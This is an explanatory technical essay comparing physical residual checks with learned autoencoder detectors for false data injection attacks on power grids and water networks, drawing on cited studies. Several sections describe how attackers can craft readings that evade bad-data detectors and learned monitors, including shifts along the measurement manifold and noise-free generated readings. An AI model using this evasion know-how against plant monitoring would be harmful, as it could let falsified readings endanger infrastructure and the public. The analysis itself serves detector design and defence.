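Consider again three meters that measure the same quantity, each with noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose their average in past data has been 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The readings vary most along the direction in which all three rise or fall together, so a linear autoencoder with one code value learns that direction. Its code represents the average of the three readings, and its decoder returns that average for every meter. The reconstruction errors are therefore the differences between the readings and their average, as are the residuals of the least-squares estimate in the physical check.

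The match is approximate because limited training data leaves the learned direction slightly off. It also requires the meters to be equally noisy. Unlike weighted least squares, a plain autoencoder does not account for each meter's precision, so if one meter were much noisier than the others, the learned direction would tilt towards it. Still, the network has in effect recovered the physical relation from data, without an equation specifying that the meters measure the same thing.

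The code provides a second test, which measures how far the readings' common value is from normal rather than how well the readings agree. The table gives the sum of the squared errors, not their average, to allow comparison with J in the earlier example.

| Readings | Sum of squared errors | Average implied by the code | Distance from 10, in standard deviations | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.4, 9.6 | 0.32 | 10.0 | 0 | No |
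| 10.0, 10.4, 14.0 | 9.71 | 11.47 | 1.47 | Yes, from the error |
| 14.0, 14.4, 13.6 | 0.32 | 14.0 | 4.0 | Yes, from the code |

If the readings are normally distributed, the 5% thresholds are 5.99 for the sum of squared errors and 1.96 standard deviations for the code. The readings in the last row agree with each other as closely as those in the first, so they pass both the physical check and the reconstruction-error test. But a value of 14 is four standard deviations from normal, so the test on the code raises an alarm.

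Engineers who monitor factories with PCA have long used both tests, calling the squared error Q and the test on the code Hotelling's T². T² is the sum of the squared code values, each divided by that value's normal variance, so in the last row it is 4², or 16. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes the two as complementary and most efficient together. In the chemical process simulated in *OperAItor* (2026), the monitor confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its threshold, set at about the 99th percentile, for three samples in a row. Its 42 inputs include the controllers' outputs, because a controller may hold a temperature steady by working unusually hard, which the temperature alone would not reveal.

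The code can raise an alarm even when the readings are true. During a record heatwave, for example, true readings from a power grid could look like the last row of the table. Zhang warns that changes in operating conditions can cause high false-alarm rates in data-driven monitoring. A test that detects lawful but unusual behaviour is open to such false alarms, and whether they are acceptable depends on how often the plant's operation changes for good reasons. The test probably suits a treatment plant that runs the same way all year better than a factory that changes products every week.

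### False readings that fit the grid's equations

The most persuasive evidence for learned detectors comes from false data injection attacks on power grids. An attacker who knows the grid's equations can choose false readings that match a different but physically possible state. The residual then stays the same, so the bad data detector is no more likely to raise an alarm than on a normal day. However, the grid may never have been in that false state before.

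Wang and colleagues simulated such an attack for every hour of 2017. The attacker understated three neighbouring loads by 15% and adjusted the generator and line readings to match. With its threshold at the 97th percentile, the autoencoder detected 93.6% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 3.5% of normal hours. Detection rates were similar at 2 a.m., 2 p.m. and 9 p.m., although demand differed greatly between those hours, so the detector had not just learned one typical demand level.

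This detector had no separate test on its code, yet it detected readings that fit the equations. In the study's simplified model, the state of a 118-bus grid has 117 unknown phase angles, but the code has only 32 values. The autoencoder can therefore reproduce only part of the measurement manifold, the part that normal operation occupies. The simulation met demand at the lowest total cost, so all 54 generators would normally share a fall in demand. The attacker's false readings showed only two generators making the whole reduction. This is physically possible but uneconomic, and probably contributed to the larger reconstruction error.

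The researchers also considered attackers who know how the grid is connected but have inaccurate values for the lines' reactances. As the errors in these values grew from 1% to 20%, the bad data detector's detection rate rose from 3.8% to 54.8%, still below the autoencoder's. For this type of attack, the learned detector did better even when the attacker's errors made the attack easier for the physical check to detect.

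Smaller falsifications are harder to detect. In one example, the attacker lowered the three loads by 10%, about 19 megawatts in total. This raised the reconstruction error from 0.00044 to 0.00075, just above the threshold of 0.00073. The false-alarm rate of 3.5% amounts to 307 false alarms in a year of hourly readings, or about six a week.

The simulated grid was probably also more regular than a real one. Wang and colleagues made its 99 loads by mixing hourly data from 32 European countries and adding random variation, but they kept the lines and their reactances fixed. An operator who takes lines out of service for maintenance would have a more varied record of normal operation. A detector trained on that record would have to accept a wider range of readings as normal, which could make false readings harder to find.

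More recent work supports the basic finding for attacks built from the grid's equations. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on normal readings and on attacks that shifted one or two state variables by 5%. The classifiers reached F1 scores of at least 0.96 on both the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, though training on examples of the attacks made the task easier than the one Wang and colleagues set. The same classifiers scored between 0 and 0.69 on false readings produced by neural networks trained on past data.

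### Covert attacks and state estimation

In a covert attack, the attacker alters the commands to a piece of equipment and replaces its sensor readings with the ones the original commands would have produced. *A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition* (Aftabi, Li and Ramanan, 2023) simulated this on the 118-bus grid. The attacker reduced a generator's output while its sensors reported the planned output. The attacker controlled only that generator's sensors, so the missing power still affected readings elsewhere.

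The detector combines residuals from three methods: a variational autoencoder that reconstructs the current hour's 358 readings, an LSTM that predicts them from previous hours, and ordinary state estimation. A neural network then classifies the combined residuals as normal or as one of three types of attack. The detector's F1 scores were above 0.998 in every test.

Aftabi and colleagues compared the hybrid with a plain autoencoder followed by a similar classifier. They treated the plain autoencoder as the counterpart of state estimation because it also compresses the readings to a smaller set of values, here 118. With clean training data, the plain autoencoder did just as well as the hybrid, with F1 scores above 0.999. The hybrid had a clear advantage only when the supposedly normal training data contained attacks.

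The study's published scores compare two learned detectors, the better of which includes state estimation, so they reveal little about how the standard grid test would perform. The study gives two reasons to expect state estimation to do poorly. The first is that minimising the residuals pulls the estimate towards the normal conditions that the false readings describe, especially if the attacker controls many sensors. The second is that the start of an attack often shows up in changes from hour to hour, which state estimation ignores. This is a good argument for using changes over time, but a Kalman filter uses them too.

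The near-perfect scores also depend on the classifier having trained on labelled examples of the same types of attack that it later faced. Aftabi and colleagues leave detecting new types to future work. Wang and colleagues' 93.6% is lower, but it is better evidence of what a detector can do without having seen an attack.

### Water networks from 2017 to 2026

Taormina and Galelli introduced autoencoders to water networks in a conference paper, *Real-Time Detection of Cyber-Physical Attacks on Water Distribution Systems Using Deep Learning* (2017), and then in their 2018 article. They trained the autoencoder on normal data only and reported that it identified every attack in the BATADAL data, including those with falsified readings, and located the affected components. The result was influential, but a detector can identify every attack by raising an alarm at some point in each one and still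 miss most of the attacked hours.

Scores for individual hours are much lower. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) trained several detectors on the normal BATADAL data. On the test attacks, a standard autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.478, with a recall of only 0.33. An LSTM autoencoder scored 0.460, and PCA with both T² and Q scored 0.504. On this benchmark, the deeper networks were no better than a linear method that also tests the code. Kravchik and Shabtai had already found that PCA often detects attacks well if researchers prepare the data carefully.

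Models that combine learning with physical knowledge can score far higher. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.979 on BATADAL for a neural network that receives measures of how far the readings violate conservation laws. Removing components one at a time showed that these physical inputs mattered most. The experiments differ, so the gap between 0.478 and 0.979 can't be attributed to the physical inputs alone.

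Detectors that learn only from normal data have also improved by accumulating evidence over time. Kampourakis and colleagues trained a network to predict readings up to ten steps ahead and raised an alarm when unusual errors persisted. They report detection reliability of up to 98% on SWaT, with false-alarm rates below 2%. Like Taormina and Galelli's result, the 98% figure counts whole attacks rather than individual time steps. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) describes BATADAL as the most widely cited benchmark for attacks on water distribution. Its data are simulated, so even a high score doesn't show how well a detector would handle the drifting sensors and undocumented repairs of a real network.

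## The case that both kinds of detector share one limit

Physical checks and learned detectors each catch some false readings that the other misses, but some researchers argue that they share a weakness because both rely only on the readings. If the false readings are exactly what the sensors would report in some other normal situation, a detector that accepts them in that situation must also accept them during an attack, and better equations or more training data would not change this.

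### A shift that leaves the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved this for the linear "DC" model of a grid in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011; shorter version 2009). Power engineers already knew that several bad readings could agree with one another, and had methods for finding such groups. But these methods all began by testing whether the residual was large, so false readings that kept it small would never reach the later steps.

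In the linear model, the readings satisfy z = Hx + e. H is a fixed table with one row for each meter and one column for each unknown, determined by how the lines connect and by their electrical properties. The weighted least-squares estimate is x̂ = Kz, where K is another fixed table, calculated from H and the precision of the meters. If the state were c and the meters had no noise, the readings would be Hc and the estimator would return exactly c, so KHc = c for any c.

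Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings. This is the change that the meters would report if the state really changed by c. The new estimate and the new residual are

K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is wrong by exactly c, but the residual is the same as before the attack, so J and all the normalised residuals are unchanged. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the attacked readings would raise an alarm only when the original readings would have. The proof holds for c of any size.

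The property that lets true readings from a record heatwave pass the test therefore lets a false report of one pass too.

### Three meters shifted together

The three meters in the earlier example measure the same quantity and read 10.0, 10.4 and 9.6. For these meters, H is a column of three ones, because each reading should rise by one when the quantity rises by one. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 4 to one, two or all three readings.

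| Meters shifted | Readings | Estimate | J | Alarm (threshold 5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.4, 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.32 | No |
| One | 14.0, 10.4, 9.6 | 11.33 | 10.99 | Yes |
| Two | 14.0, 14.4, 9.6 | 12.67 | 14.19 | Yes |
| All three | 14.0, 14.4, 13.6 | 14.0 | 0.32 | No |

Shifting all three meters moves the estimate from 10 to 14 and leaves J at 0.32. Shifting only two raises an alarm, but one that would mislead the operator. The standard procedure removes the reading with the largest normalised residual, which is 9.6, the only one that was not shifted. The two remaining readings agree, and the new estimate is 14.2.

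A linear autoencoder with one code value has the same blind spot, because it too compares each reading with the average of all three. More generally, a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't change when the readings move along a direction the network has learned.

The separate test on the code would catch this shift. But an attacker who added 1 instead of 4 would pass both tests, because an average of 11 is only one standard deviation from normal. Testing the code limits how far an attacker can move the estimate undetected, but it doesn't remove the blind spot.

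### What the attacker must know and control

In the three-meter example, the attacker has to control every meter. In larger grids, an attacker who controls any set of more than *m* − *n* meters can always find a shift that leaves the residual unchanged. For the 118-bus model with 490 meters, that threshold is about three-quarters of the meters.

Fewer meters may be enough, depending on where they are. When Liu, Ning and Reiter picked meters at random, an attacker with less than 10% of them almost never had a suitable shift available. With 30%, the probability of having one was about 0.1 on the 118-bus grid and 0.6 on a 300-bus grid. But if the attacker could choose which meters to control, four were enough in every grid the researchers tested, including the 300-bus grid, which has 1,122 meters.

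An attacker can need so few meters because most parts of a grid aren't directly connected. A bus at the edge may have only one line. Changing its phase angle affects four readings: the flow at each end of that line and the power injected at each of the two buses it joins. Such an attack falsifies readings for only a small part of the grid. On the 300-bus grid, the attacker usually needed about ten meters to put a chosen error into a particular phase angle.

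The attacker also needs H, which depends on the grid's configuration. That configuration changes with daily maintenance and unplanned outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong even if the software doesn't detect it. For these reasons, Liu, Ning and Reiter concluded that the attacks did not pose an immediate threat to power grids.

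Wang and colleagues found that the attack is easier to detect when the attacker has inaccurate values for the lines. But false readings that differ slightly from Hc will still pass if the original residual was far enough below the threshold, because the residual can grow by no more than that difference.

### The measurement manifold

The two-line proof applies only to a linear model, but its geometric idea also applies to nonlinear models. The residual measures how far the actual readings are from the measurement manifold, the set of noise-free readings that the equations allow. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, describe the manifold as a flat subspace in the linear model and a curved surface in the full alternating-current (AC) model. In either model, moving readings along the manifold doesn't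 increase the residual.

Curvature makes this harder for the attacker. Suppose one meter measures the voltage across a one-ohm resistor and another measures the power it uses, which is the voltage squared. At 10 volts the readings are 10 and 100, and the manifold is the curve of all pairs (V, V²). An attacker using a linear approximation would assume that each extra volt adds 20 watts. To fake a reading of 11 volts, they would report 120 watts instead of the correct 121. For 13 volts, they would report 160 instead of 169, so tripling the shift makes the error nine times as large. An attacker who knew the exact relation would report 13 volts and 169 watts, and the two readings would agree.

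In an AC grid, normal readings consist of a point on the manifold plus meter noise. If false readings consist of a different point on the manifold plus the same kind of noise, J has almost the same distribution as it does for normal readings, so the false readings pass about as often, regardless of how the attacker produced them.

The readings that an autoencoder can reconstruct exactly form a surface, and the detector passes readings close to it. This surface may differ from the measurement manifold. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose surface covered only part of the manifold, which helps explain why it caught most attacks that satisfied the grid's equations. Li and colleagues also note that attacks of the kind Liu, Ning and Reiter studied can leave patterns over time that learned detectors can detect.

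The proof for the grid test therefore doesn't by itself show that an attacker can evade a learned detector. To pass both, false readings must be close to both surfaces at once. If the network can reconstruct only readings like those in its training data, an attacker could report the flows of 3 a.m. at 6 p.m., but not a combination of flows that the grid has never had. Nothing guarantees that the network is limited in this way.

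### Plants that change over time

If an attacker replays the 3 a.m. flows at 6 p.m., they should conflict with the readings from a minute earlier. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) work out how much a detector gains by using the relation between earlier and later readings. They compare static monitors, which test each set of readings separately, with dynamic monitors, which also use equations for how the plant changes. The grid's bad data detector is a static monitor, and a detector based on a Kalman filter is a dynamic one.

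A static monitor can't detect an attack that changes only the plant. If someone shuts down a generator, the true readings still describe a possible state of the grid, so they are consistent with one another.

A dynamic monitor is harder to evade, but an attack is still undetectable if the readings throughout the attack match those the plant would have produced without an attack from some other starting state. For example, if a tank's level sensor has read half a metre too high since before monitoring began, and the flows in and out don't depend on the level, the readings are exactly those of a tank that started half a metre fuller. No calculation based on them can reveal the error. If the monitor had been tracking the true level before the error began, the readings would have jumped suddenly in a way the flows couldn't explain.

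In the 14-bus grid, four falsified readings are enough to evade the static test. Pasqualetti and colleagues also considered a dynamic monitor with one trustworthy measurement, the angle of a generator's rotor. This monitor would detect any falsification of the other readings, even if the attacker controlled all of them. It can reconstruct the state of the entire grid from how that one angle changes over time, then compare every other reading with the result. This depends on the rotor measurement being genuine, and the analysis assumes an exact linear model without noise. In a real grid, one angle would give a much less precise estimate of the grid's state.

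Two of their other examples show that a dynamic monitor can also fail completely. In a model with three generators, the monitor received only the first generator's rotor angle and speed. An attacker who could change the load at two buses made the other two generators unstable while both readings stayed normal. In a model of a water network with seven pressure sensors, an attacker stole water from a reservoir undetected by falsifying one sensor's readings and adjusting a pump so that the other six still read as expected.

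Both attackers know everything about the system, including its full state at every moment. If the plant is linear, a monitor that sends secret test signals into it does no better against these attackers than one that only watches. Replay is easier to expose because old recordings don't contain the response to a new signal, so Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that it is not the worst case.

Noise gives the attacker more freedom, because the residual only has to stay below the alarm limit rather than match a normal run exactly. Huisman and colleagues show that under these conditions the error in the estimated state may grow without bound. With a suitably designed estimator, the error stays bounded if the sensors the attacker can't alter would be enough to track the plant on their own. Engineers can therefore assess any group of vulnerable sensors by checking whether the plant could still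 be monitored without them.

### An attacker who learns from past readings

These results assume that the attacker knows the plant's equations. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) tests an attacker who doesn't have a map of the grid or the electrical properties of its lines. The attacker has past readings, knows the general form of the AC power equations, and can alter every reading in the main experiments.

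They simulated six IEEE grids with 14, 30, 39, 57, 118 and 200 buses. For each, they generated 1,440 sets of readings, using real demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility and random changes in load and generation. The meter noise had a standard deviation of 2%, which they describe as typical of SCADA.

Two detectors checked the false readings. One, the standard bad data detector, used a chi-squared threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The other, a learned detector, raised an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on normal data. Each was therefore designed to pass clean readings 95% of the time.

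| Size of the shift, relative to the base size | Evasion rate, bad data detector | Evasion rate, learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

Neither detector did much better than a device that ignored the readings and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time, which would have an evasion rate of 95%. Even for the largest shift, the bad data detector raised an alarm on 7.6% of attacked readings and the learned detector on 5.4%, compared with the 5% expected for clean readings.

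The learned detector accepted more false readings at every size, by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Xiao and Weng attribute this to its lack of an explicit physical model. The gap is small compared with what the detectors have in common. Xiao and Weng do not say which of the six grids these figures come from.

For small shifts, the evasion rates are higher than the 95% pass rate expected for clean readings. An ideal attack would leave that rate unchanged, so either the detectors' real false-alarm rates were a little below 5% or the altered readings were slightly less noisy than genuine ones. Xiao and Weng compare their results with the designed rate, not a rate measured on clean readings, so a difference of one or two points from 95% means little.

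The result doesn't depend on the 5% false-alarm rate. Xiao and Weng varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% and found that, at the base size, false readings passed both detectors in every grid at least as often as the detectors were designed to pass clean ones. False readings from two earlier data-driven methods passed the bad data detector less often, especially at more sensitive settings. In the 14-bus grid, the estimated states moved roughly in parallel with the true ones, so an operator would have seen normal variation around the wrong values.

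These rates are for one set of readings at a time, and a long attack gives a detector many chances to catch it. With a set every four seconds, the largest shift would raise the number of alarms from about 45 an hour to about 68. If the noise were independent from one set to the next, the normal hourly count would typically vary by only six or seven, so an operator who counted alarms could notice the largest shift within an hour or so. Counting would not reveal a shift of the base size, at which the bad data detector's rate was 4.9%. Counting would also require the normal false-alarm rate to be very steady, which is unlikely when small errors in the assumed meter noise can change it so much.

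### Whether the theorem explains the experiment

Xiao and Weng also offer a theorem about false readings that an attacker produces with the help of an autoencoder. According to the theorem, if the autoencoder reconstructs every normal reading exactly, these false readings will pass the bad data detector at least as often as the detector is designed to pass clean ones, however large the shift.

But the normal readings in the theorem include meter noise. In the three-meter example, suppose the code represents the average. The readings 10.0, 10.4 and 9.6 average 10.0, and so do 10.1, 10.2 and 9.7. Both sets produce the same code and therefore the same reconstruction, which must be wrong for at least one of them. A different code might separate these two sets, but one number can't preserve three independent noise values, at least with the continuous functions that neural networks use. The same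 is true of any code with fewer numbers than there are meters. A code with as many numbers as meters could copy every reading, possible or not, so exact reconstruction would no longer show that the network had learned the manifold.

Trained networks tend to remove noise. Liu, Wu and Liu examined readings generated by three kinds of network on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids. The median J was between 4 and 44 times lower than for normal readings, because the networks had learned the predictable part of the readings and dropped most of the random part. The standard grid test flagged only 1% to 5% of these attacks, because it flags only values of J that are too high. The low J is good evidence that trained networks don't reconstruct readings exactly, but it may not appear in Xiao and Weng's attacks, because they altered real readings, which keep their noise, while the networks in the newer study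 replaced the readings outright.

The experiment also departs from the theorem's prediction that the size of a shift doesn't affect evasion. As shifts get larger in the table, the evasion rate falls by 4.6 points for the bad data detector and 3.8 for the learned one. Xiao and Weng acknowledge this and explain that limited training data and an imperfect model make larger shifts easier to detect.

The geometric argument still holds without the theorem. False readings that consist of a point on the manifold plus ordinary noise will pass. The theorem was meant to show that an attacker without the grid's equations can produce such readings. The evidence for that comes from the experiment, where such an attacker came close in simulated grids whose connections and line properties stayed fixed. The experiment doesn't show that the attacker can do so for shifts of any size.

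### Fewer meters and less past data

Assuming that an attacker can access every meter is generous to the attacker, so Xiao and Weng also limited how many readings the attacker could change in the 14-bus grid. As they lowered the limit, the rate of evading the bad data detector fell gradually, then sharply. The number of meters at which the sharp drop occurs is uncertain, because Xiao and Weng state that they used 14 meters but report results for attackers who control up to 20.

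Four meters were enough in the earlier work because the attacker knew the grid's equations and could choose a place where a change of state affects only four readings. But an attacker who has learned an approximate manifold and can alter only some of the readings will usually leave the rest inconsistent with the false ones.

The amount of past data matters too. When Xiao and Weng reduced the number of past sets of readings from 1,440 to 144, evasion fell more slowly for their attack than for the two earlier methods. Even 1,440 is a modest number, since a control centre that stored one set a minute would collect that many in a day, although one day would probably cover a narrower range of conditions than the simulations did. An attacker can sometimes find out from public sources which buses are connected, but knowing this increased evasion only slightly.

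Li and colleagues expect attacks that rely on learning to weaken for the same reasons, and add two more, inaccurate records and changes in the grid since the data were collected. They treat an attacker with abundant, accurate data as a worst case for testing detectors. Inaccurate records and a changing grid would also harm a learned detector, which trains on the same kind of data. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* describes this as a symmetry between attack and defence, in which a defender who relies on the same measurements as the attacker has no advantage in telling false readings from normal variation. The defender's advantage has to come from something the attacker lacks, such as an accurate map of the grid or a meter the attacker can't reach.

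## Why a learned detector can accept readings that a physical check rejects

An accurate map or a protected meter helps only if the detector raises an alarm when readings conflict with it, and a learned detector may not. A physical check accepts readings close to the measurement manifold, with a tolerance set by the meter noise. An autoencoder accepts readings that it reconstructs about as well as normal ones, so its tolerance depends on its usual reconstruction error instead.

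In simulations by Xiao and Weng, the learned detector accepted only one or two percentage points more of the false readings than the grid test did, but those readings were designed to stay near the manifold. The gap can be much wider when a false reading breaks a physical relation. Researchers have proposed several causes, but experiments support only some of them.

### Small errors and large daily swings

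Suppose two pressure gauges sit close together on one pipe. Demand and pump switching move both readings up and down with a standard deviation of 10 kilopascals, but the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1 kilopascals. An attacker adds 0.5 kilopascals to one gauge's reading.

A physical check subtracts one reading from the other. The offset is five standard deviations of the difference, so the squared offset divided by the variance is 25, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

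A learned detector usually first divides each signal by its standard deviation, so that a flow in the hundreds doesn't outweigh a level of two metres. The offset is only 0.05 standard deviations. If the autoencoder's usual error on each gauge is 0.1 standard deviations, or one kilopascal, the offset is half the usual error.

| Quantity tested | Normal standard deviation | Change due to the offset | Change in standard deviations |
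|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the gauges | 0.1 kPa | 0.5 kPa | 5 |
| Autoencoder's error on the altered gauge | 1 kPa | 0.5 kPa | 0.5 |
| Reading of the altered gauge | 10 kPa | 0.5 kPa | 0.05 |
| Squared error averaged over 43 signals (scaled) | 0.0022 | 0.00006 | 0.03 |

The last row uses 43 signals because the BATADAL data have that many. If every signal has a usual error of 0.1, the average squared error is about 0.01, and it varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of about 0.0022 (assuming independent, normally distributed errors). The offset adds 0.0025 to the gauge's squared error, which raises the average by 0.00006. This assumes that the network reconstructs the gauge's true value, which is the best case for detection. If the detector averaged the hourly errors over time, the offset would take about 17 months to reach three standard deviations. Testing the gauge's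 squared error alone would shorten this to about 12 days.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that learned detectors summarise normal behaviour by its largest variations, which in a water network come from daily demand and pump switching. A replayed tank level or a moderate offset fits within those variations. A physical check isolates a relation that normally varies very little, so the same falsification is large by comparison. They proposed this explanation after physical checks written by a language model outperformed learned detectors on the BATADAL data.

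The offset goes unnoticed in this example because we assumed a usual error of 0.1, while the gauges actually differ by only about 0.01 on the same scale. Large swings alone would not hide it. A linear autoencoder with one code value, trained on only these two gauges, would learn that they move together. Its error would then depend on their difference, and the offset would stand out by five standard deviations, as it does in the physical check.

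Reconstruction errors of that size are likely when a network models a whole plant, because training reduces the total squared error over all signals. Reconstructing one gauge perfectly would remove only 0.01 from that total, while a signal with an error of 0.5 adds 0.25. A network with a short code and limited training may therefore never learn exactly how closely the gauges agree. Wang and colleagues found that their network had "sacrificed" some measurements, which is consistent with this explanation.

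A detector can also miss the offset because an ordinary reconstruction error weights every signal equally and ignores correlations between their errors. If the network misjudges the pipe pressure by the same amount on both gauges, the difference between its two errors is still tiny, and a test that accounted for their correlation would find the offset. When the two errors are unrelated, no such test can find it.

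The variance explanation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated it. The physical detector in the BATADAL comparison scales each check by that check's normal variation and uses the largest result, so it differs from an autoencoder in the relations it tests, their scaling and the alarm rule. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues removed the plant description and signal names, the language model still recovered most of the physical relations from normal data. This narrows the possible explanations, because it shows that the data contained the necessary information and the learned detectors made poor use of it.

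### Inputs outside the training data

Training lowers an autoencoder's error on normal readings but does not directly raise its error on abnormal ones. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that a network can reconstruct abnormal inputs almost perfectly, even if it was trained only on normal data.

PCA and linear autoencoders provably have zero reconstruction error on some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, because they have no error along the directions they have learned.

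Nonlinear networks can behave similarly. Many use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, so the network's output continues in a straight line, as a linear network's would. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on two-dimensional points and mapped the error across the plane. In one case, a region well outside the training data had lower errors than much of the area occupied by normal points.

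A physical check might also accept the abnormal readings that a learned detector accepts. In the simplest example, the two coordinates of every normal point are equal, like the readings of two perfect gauges of the same quantity. The network accepts enormous values as long as the two are equal, and a check that only compared the gauges would accept them too.

The two detectors differ when the relation is curved. In another of the paper's datasets, one coordinate is roughly the square of the other, like the power and voltage of the one-ohm resistor in the earlier example. The networks extrapolated in straight lines beyond the training data, while the true curve keeps bending.

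The autoencoder of Wang and colleagues uses sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs. Bouman and Heskes found that this makes inputs far from the training data hard to reconstruct. But when the training points formed two clusters, a sigmoid network also reconstructed points in part of the gap between them with low error. A plant with separate day and night modes might produce such clusters. If the resistor had only run near 10 and 20 volts, a network that filled the gap with a straight line would accept 250 watts at 15 volts instead of the correct 225.

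The problem also appeared in a larger network trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. Bouman and Heskes chose a code outside the usual range, decoded it into an image and ran that image through the network. The image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while every training image had an error of at least 8.47. Each code was only two numbers long, so using a short code doesn't prevent the problem.

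These experiments show that autoencoders can accept abnormal inputs, but not how often they do so in an industrial plant. Bouman and Heskes searched for the failures with full access to the network, and none of their data came from industry. The failures also depended on the random starting weights and sometimes disappeared after one more pass through the training data. Distant inputs probably do not explain misses on the concealed BATADAL attacks, where most signals stay within their normal ranges, but gaps between operating modes could contribute.

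### Code length, thresholds and averaging

In Xiao and Weng's extreme example of an autoencoder with too much freedom, every normal reading is a square, so none is negative. The encoder takes the cube root of a reading and the decoder cubes the result, so the network reproduces every reading exactly, including impossible ones such as −8. The code is as long as the input, so the network doesn't have to learn what makes a reading possible.

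The best code length is hard to find for a whole plant. When Xiao and Weng varied their autoencoder's code from 1 to 40 values on the 14-bus grid, the error on normal readings fell rapidly and became negligible above 26, the number of free state variables by their count. Additional values barely reduce the error on normal readings but may help the network copy false ones.

*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) measured this effect in particle physics, where the normal data varied in four independent ways and the anomalies in five. Autoencoders with five-value codes had at most a tenth of the reconstruction error of those with shorter codes. But they were worse at detecting anomalies than autoencoders with four-value codes, because they could reconstruct many of the anomalies too.

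A code that is too short also causes misses, because it raises the error on normal readings and therefore the threshold. Wang and colleagues found this on the 118-bus grid when they cut the code to eight values. Experiments therefore support the claim that codes can cause misses by being either too short or too long, although the evidence on long codes comes from outside industry.

The 118-bus detector also shows how much averaging can dilute a single sensor's error. It averages errors over 339 readings. At the time of the example attack, which only just caused an alarm, one sensor's error would have had to be about 15 times the typical error to raise the average above the threshold.

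The timing of the attack also mattered. Over the 12 hours that Wang and colleagues plotted, the normal average ranged from 0.00031 to 0.00056. If the attack had come at the lowest point and added the same amount, the average would have reached only 0.00062, below the threshold of 0.00073, and the detector would have accepted the false readings.

Averaging also weakens J on large grids. Giving each sensor its own threshold in an autoencoder would help detect a large error on one sensor, but it wouldn't reveal the false gauge reading in a single scan, because the offset is smaller than the autoencoder's usual error on that gauge.

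A loose threshold doesn't explain the published gaps either. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues set every detector's threshold by the same percentile rule, after the same smoothing. Xiao and Weng designed both of their detectors for a 5% false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates on new data may still differ, so a careful comparison requires measuring them.

### Relations missing from the input

A detector can't reject readings for breaking a relation that its inputs don't contain. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested this with four data-driven detectors, none of them an autoencoder. The attacker had recorded normal traffic and could change the readings sent to the monitor, but had no model of the plant.

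When the attacker reported constant values, three of the detectors detected almost nothing. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06 for a detector that follows one tank level over time, from 0.28 to zero for one that predicts a pressure from its own past, and from 0.47 to 0.0005 for one that uses rules learned from data about many signals. Many of those rules apply only when something in the plant changes, so they did not apply to the constant readings.

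The fourth detector was a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal inputs. It received readings from three sensors and the same sensors' readings 100 steps later, and its recall stayed at 1.00. Only an attacker who replayed old readings from all three sensors could evade it.

Erba and Tippenhauer then found that the detector's recall against constant values fell to zero when they removed the later readings from its input, and also when they kept only one sensor's current reading and its reading 100 steps later. When they restored the full input but trained the detector on normal data alone, it resisted the attacks as before. Its resistance therefore came from using several sensors and their changes over time, rather than from training on attacks.

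This is the clearest experiment on causes in industrial data, but it doesn't show that physical checks are immune to attack. Averages satisfy any linear relation that the individual readings satisfy. Over a long period, a tank's average inflow roughly equals its average outflow, so a water balance might also accept readings held constant at their averages. Constant readings are still suspicious, because real meters have noise.

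### What the physical residual keeps

State estimation makes missing noise much easier to find because it removes changes in the plant's state from the residual, leaving only the part of the meter noise that the estimate can't absorb. With the two gauges, subtracting one reading from the other cancels swings of 10 and leaves a difference of about 0.1.

Suppose an attacker's network produces readings for two gauges that follow the real swings but contain no noise. The variance of each gauge falls from 100.005 to 100, a change far too small to notice, but the variance of the difference between the gauges falls from 0.01 to zero.

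Liu, Wu and Liu explain why neural networks tend to produce readings with too little noise, which the usual test misses. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by returning the average of all the readings that share the same code, and noise that the code doesn't record averages out to zero.

Their remedy is a two-sided test, which uses the same J but also raises an alarm when J is too small. They set the limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of J on 1,200 sets of normal readings, which gave a range of 25.0 to 59.7 on the 14-bus grid. They then tested three types of attack, each using a different network to replace the readings: one that predicts all the readings from a few of them, an autoencoder, and a network that combines an autoencoder with adversarial training (in which a second network tries to tell real data from generated data).

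| Grid | Network that produced the false readings | Median J, normal | Median J, false | Detected by usual test | Detected by two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Prediction from a few readings | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14-bus | Autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14-bus | Adversarial | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
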